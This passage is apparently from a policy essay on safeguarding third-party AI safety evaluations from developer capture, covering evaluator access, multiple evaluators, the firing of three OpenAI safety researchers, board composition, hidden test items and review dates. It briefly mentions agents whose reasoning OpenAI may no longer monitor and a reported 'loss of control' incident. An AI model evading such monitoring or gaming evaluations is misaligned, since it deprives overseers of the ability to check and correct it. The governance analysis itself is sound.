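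Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

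Anthropic doesn't give all evaluators the terms it gave METR. Those with the least access, such as SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after its current review of the chemical and biological part of a risk report. A trial period is reasonable for an organization that will handle dangerous information, but it also gives a new evaluator a reason to be less critical in its first report.

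### Several evaluators and published disagreement

A second evaluator can catch flaws the first missed. If three evaluators each have an independent 70 percent chance of finding a flaw, at least one will find it about 97 percent of the time. If all three use the same faulty method, the chance stays close to 70 percent. OpenAI's assessors will mostly examine different things. ITPro reports that METR will focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Transluce looks for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. This division lets them examine more issues but provides fewer second opinions on each one.

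Full duplication would be expensive. Apollo's pilot takes six people four months, or 24 person-months. Having three teams of that size examine each of ten models a year would take 60 full-time people. At Thomas's estimate of $1 million a year for a good AI engineer, that would cost $60 million a year, six times CAISSI's annual budget. Many evaluators presumably earn less, but computing time would add to the cost.

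Developers also worry that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. One measure discussed in October would have stopped people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets but would also make it harder for the same people to apply the same rule to two companies' models, which is much of the point of shared evaluation.

Publishing disagreements is a less burdensome safeguard. METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in May and released two versions of its review, the original and one that anticipated Anthropic's changes, with an appendix on the differences. A standards committee could likewise attach minority opinions to a test method, so later readers would know, for example, that two of seven members wanted to count cheating attempts as successes. The disadvantage is that a developer would also learn who disagreed with it.

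### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators need employees willing to speak frankly, and a dispute at OpenAI may have made this harder. Around the start of October 2026, the company fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organizations, and he denied sharing any intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She replied that she had once needed access to the inbox for her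 work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove that access.

OpenAI gave a different account, saying the three researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. It called this a "significant breach of trust" (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). The company denied firing anyone for raising concerns and said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter, which asked for continued work with outside evaluators. METR declined to comment (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)).

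In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz observes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but the public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but OpenAI signed an agreement with METR in November, which counts against that prediction. It is harder to observe whether the dismissals discouraged employees from talking, because nobody can count conversations that didn't take place.

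The Forum's ban on retaliation protects evaluators but not the employees who talk to them. A contract could protect employees by listing in advance what they may tell an evaluator and barring the developer from punishing them for it. This would increase the developer's risk of leaks, and the list would miss some things that turned out to matter.

### Independent boards and government approval

FINRA's board has a majority of independent members, and ANSI normally limits any one interest to a third of the seats on a safety committee. Either rule can stop developers from adopting a standard by themselves. Neither prevents independent members from gradually adopting the developers' view, and if the independent majority is narrow, a few such shifts could give developers control.

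Suppose a board has 23 members, the developers always vote together, and each independent member has a one-in-ten chance of siding with them.

| Developers' seats | Independent seats | Independents the developers need | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 2 | 38% |
| 8 | 15 | 4 | 6% |
| 5 | 18 | 7 | 0.1% |

Giving five more seats to independents therefore helps much more than giving them a bare majority did. The calculation assumes that the independents decide separately. If several of them rely on the same developer for access, the real chances in the lower two rows are higher than shown. A board with few developers also knows less about the models, although it could invite developers to speak without giving them votes.

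Requiring government approval prevents developers from putting a self-serving rule into force alone. But an agency that can only approve or reject a rule, like the median member facing a single drafter, will accept a weak one if the alternative is none. Approval therefore protects existing rules better than it improves new ones, unless the agency can also change the text, as the SEC can with FINRA's rules.

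Approval also takes time, and the agency may be weaker or more political than the body it supervises. CAISI, with its small budget and acting director, would struggle to check a complicated test method against the developers' own data.

### Hidden tests, job changes and review dates

Keeping test items secret stops developers from training on the answers, but only until the test runs. A model usually runs on its developer's computers, where the company can record every question unless a contract or a technical barrier prevents it. Testers could write new items for each round, which is expensive, or run the model somewhere else, which would worry any developer that keeps its weights secret. Secrecy also hides mistakes in the items, as it did with FrontierMath. A few specialists without ties to any developer could check the items in confidence.

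A cooling-off period makes people wait, perhaps for a year, before they move between an evaluator and a developer it has tested, so they have less reason to write a favorable report in the hope of a job. In a small field, this makes it harder to hire people who have just left a developer, who often know the most about its models. The rule also doesn't cover the sale of a whole organization. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A contract could bar a developer from buying its evaluator for some time after an assessment, but the evaluator's investors would dislike that.

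Automatic review dates make it harder to keep an outdated rule by never discussing it. They are safest if the old rule stays in force until members agree on a new one. But regular reviews also give opponents of a strict test repeated chances to weaken it, and they take up members' time. A six-month review every year would occupy the committee for half of every year. The committee might do better to start a review only when several models score above 90 percent.

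### Which decisions stay exposed

These safeguards protect some of the decisions in a shared evaluation much better than others.

| Decision | Most useful safeguards | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Which models to test | Independent majority, government approval | Models that a developer uses internally without announcing them |
| Which dangers to look for | Several evaluators, review dates | Dangers that no member or funder wants to study |
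| How hard to try | Repeat tests by another team | The budget for staff and computing time |
| What access to give | Published terms of access | The developer's power to refuse |
| How to score | Hidden items, published disagreement | Which figure becomes the official one |
| Who tests | Outside assignment, cooling-off periods | The small number of qualified organizations |
| Who pays | Pooled or public funding | Control of the pool |
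| What becomes public | A right to contest redactions | Confidential evidence and what staff say |
| What follows from a bad result | Government approval of thresholds | The decision to release, unless a law covers it |
| Who may change the rules | Independent majority, review dates | The advantage of whoever writes the draft |

Scoring is among the easier decisions to protect from capture. A committee can publish a result under each disputed scoring rule, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol, which requires little beyond some extra analysis. Members would still have to choose which figure triggers a duty, but others could see the alternatives.

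Access is harder to secure, because no voluntary safeguard can make a company admit an evaluator. Even a well-funded METR with a seat on an independent board would need the company's invitation. A law can compel access, and the EU's lets the Commission demand access to a model, though the Commission would need people who can use that access well.

The decision about how to respond to a bad result may be the most exposed to capture. METR can now publish a finding that Anthropic dislikes, but under its reported terms it can't delay a release. Courts can act after something has gone wrong. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. To stop a dangerous release beforehand, someone outside the company needs the authority to block it, but that authority would then become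 the most valuable target for capture.
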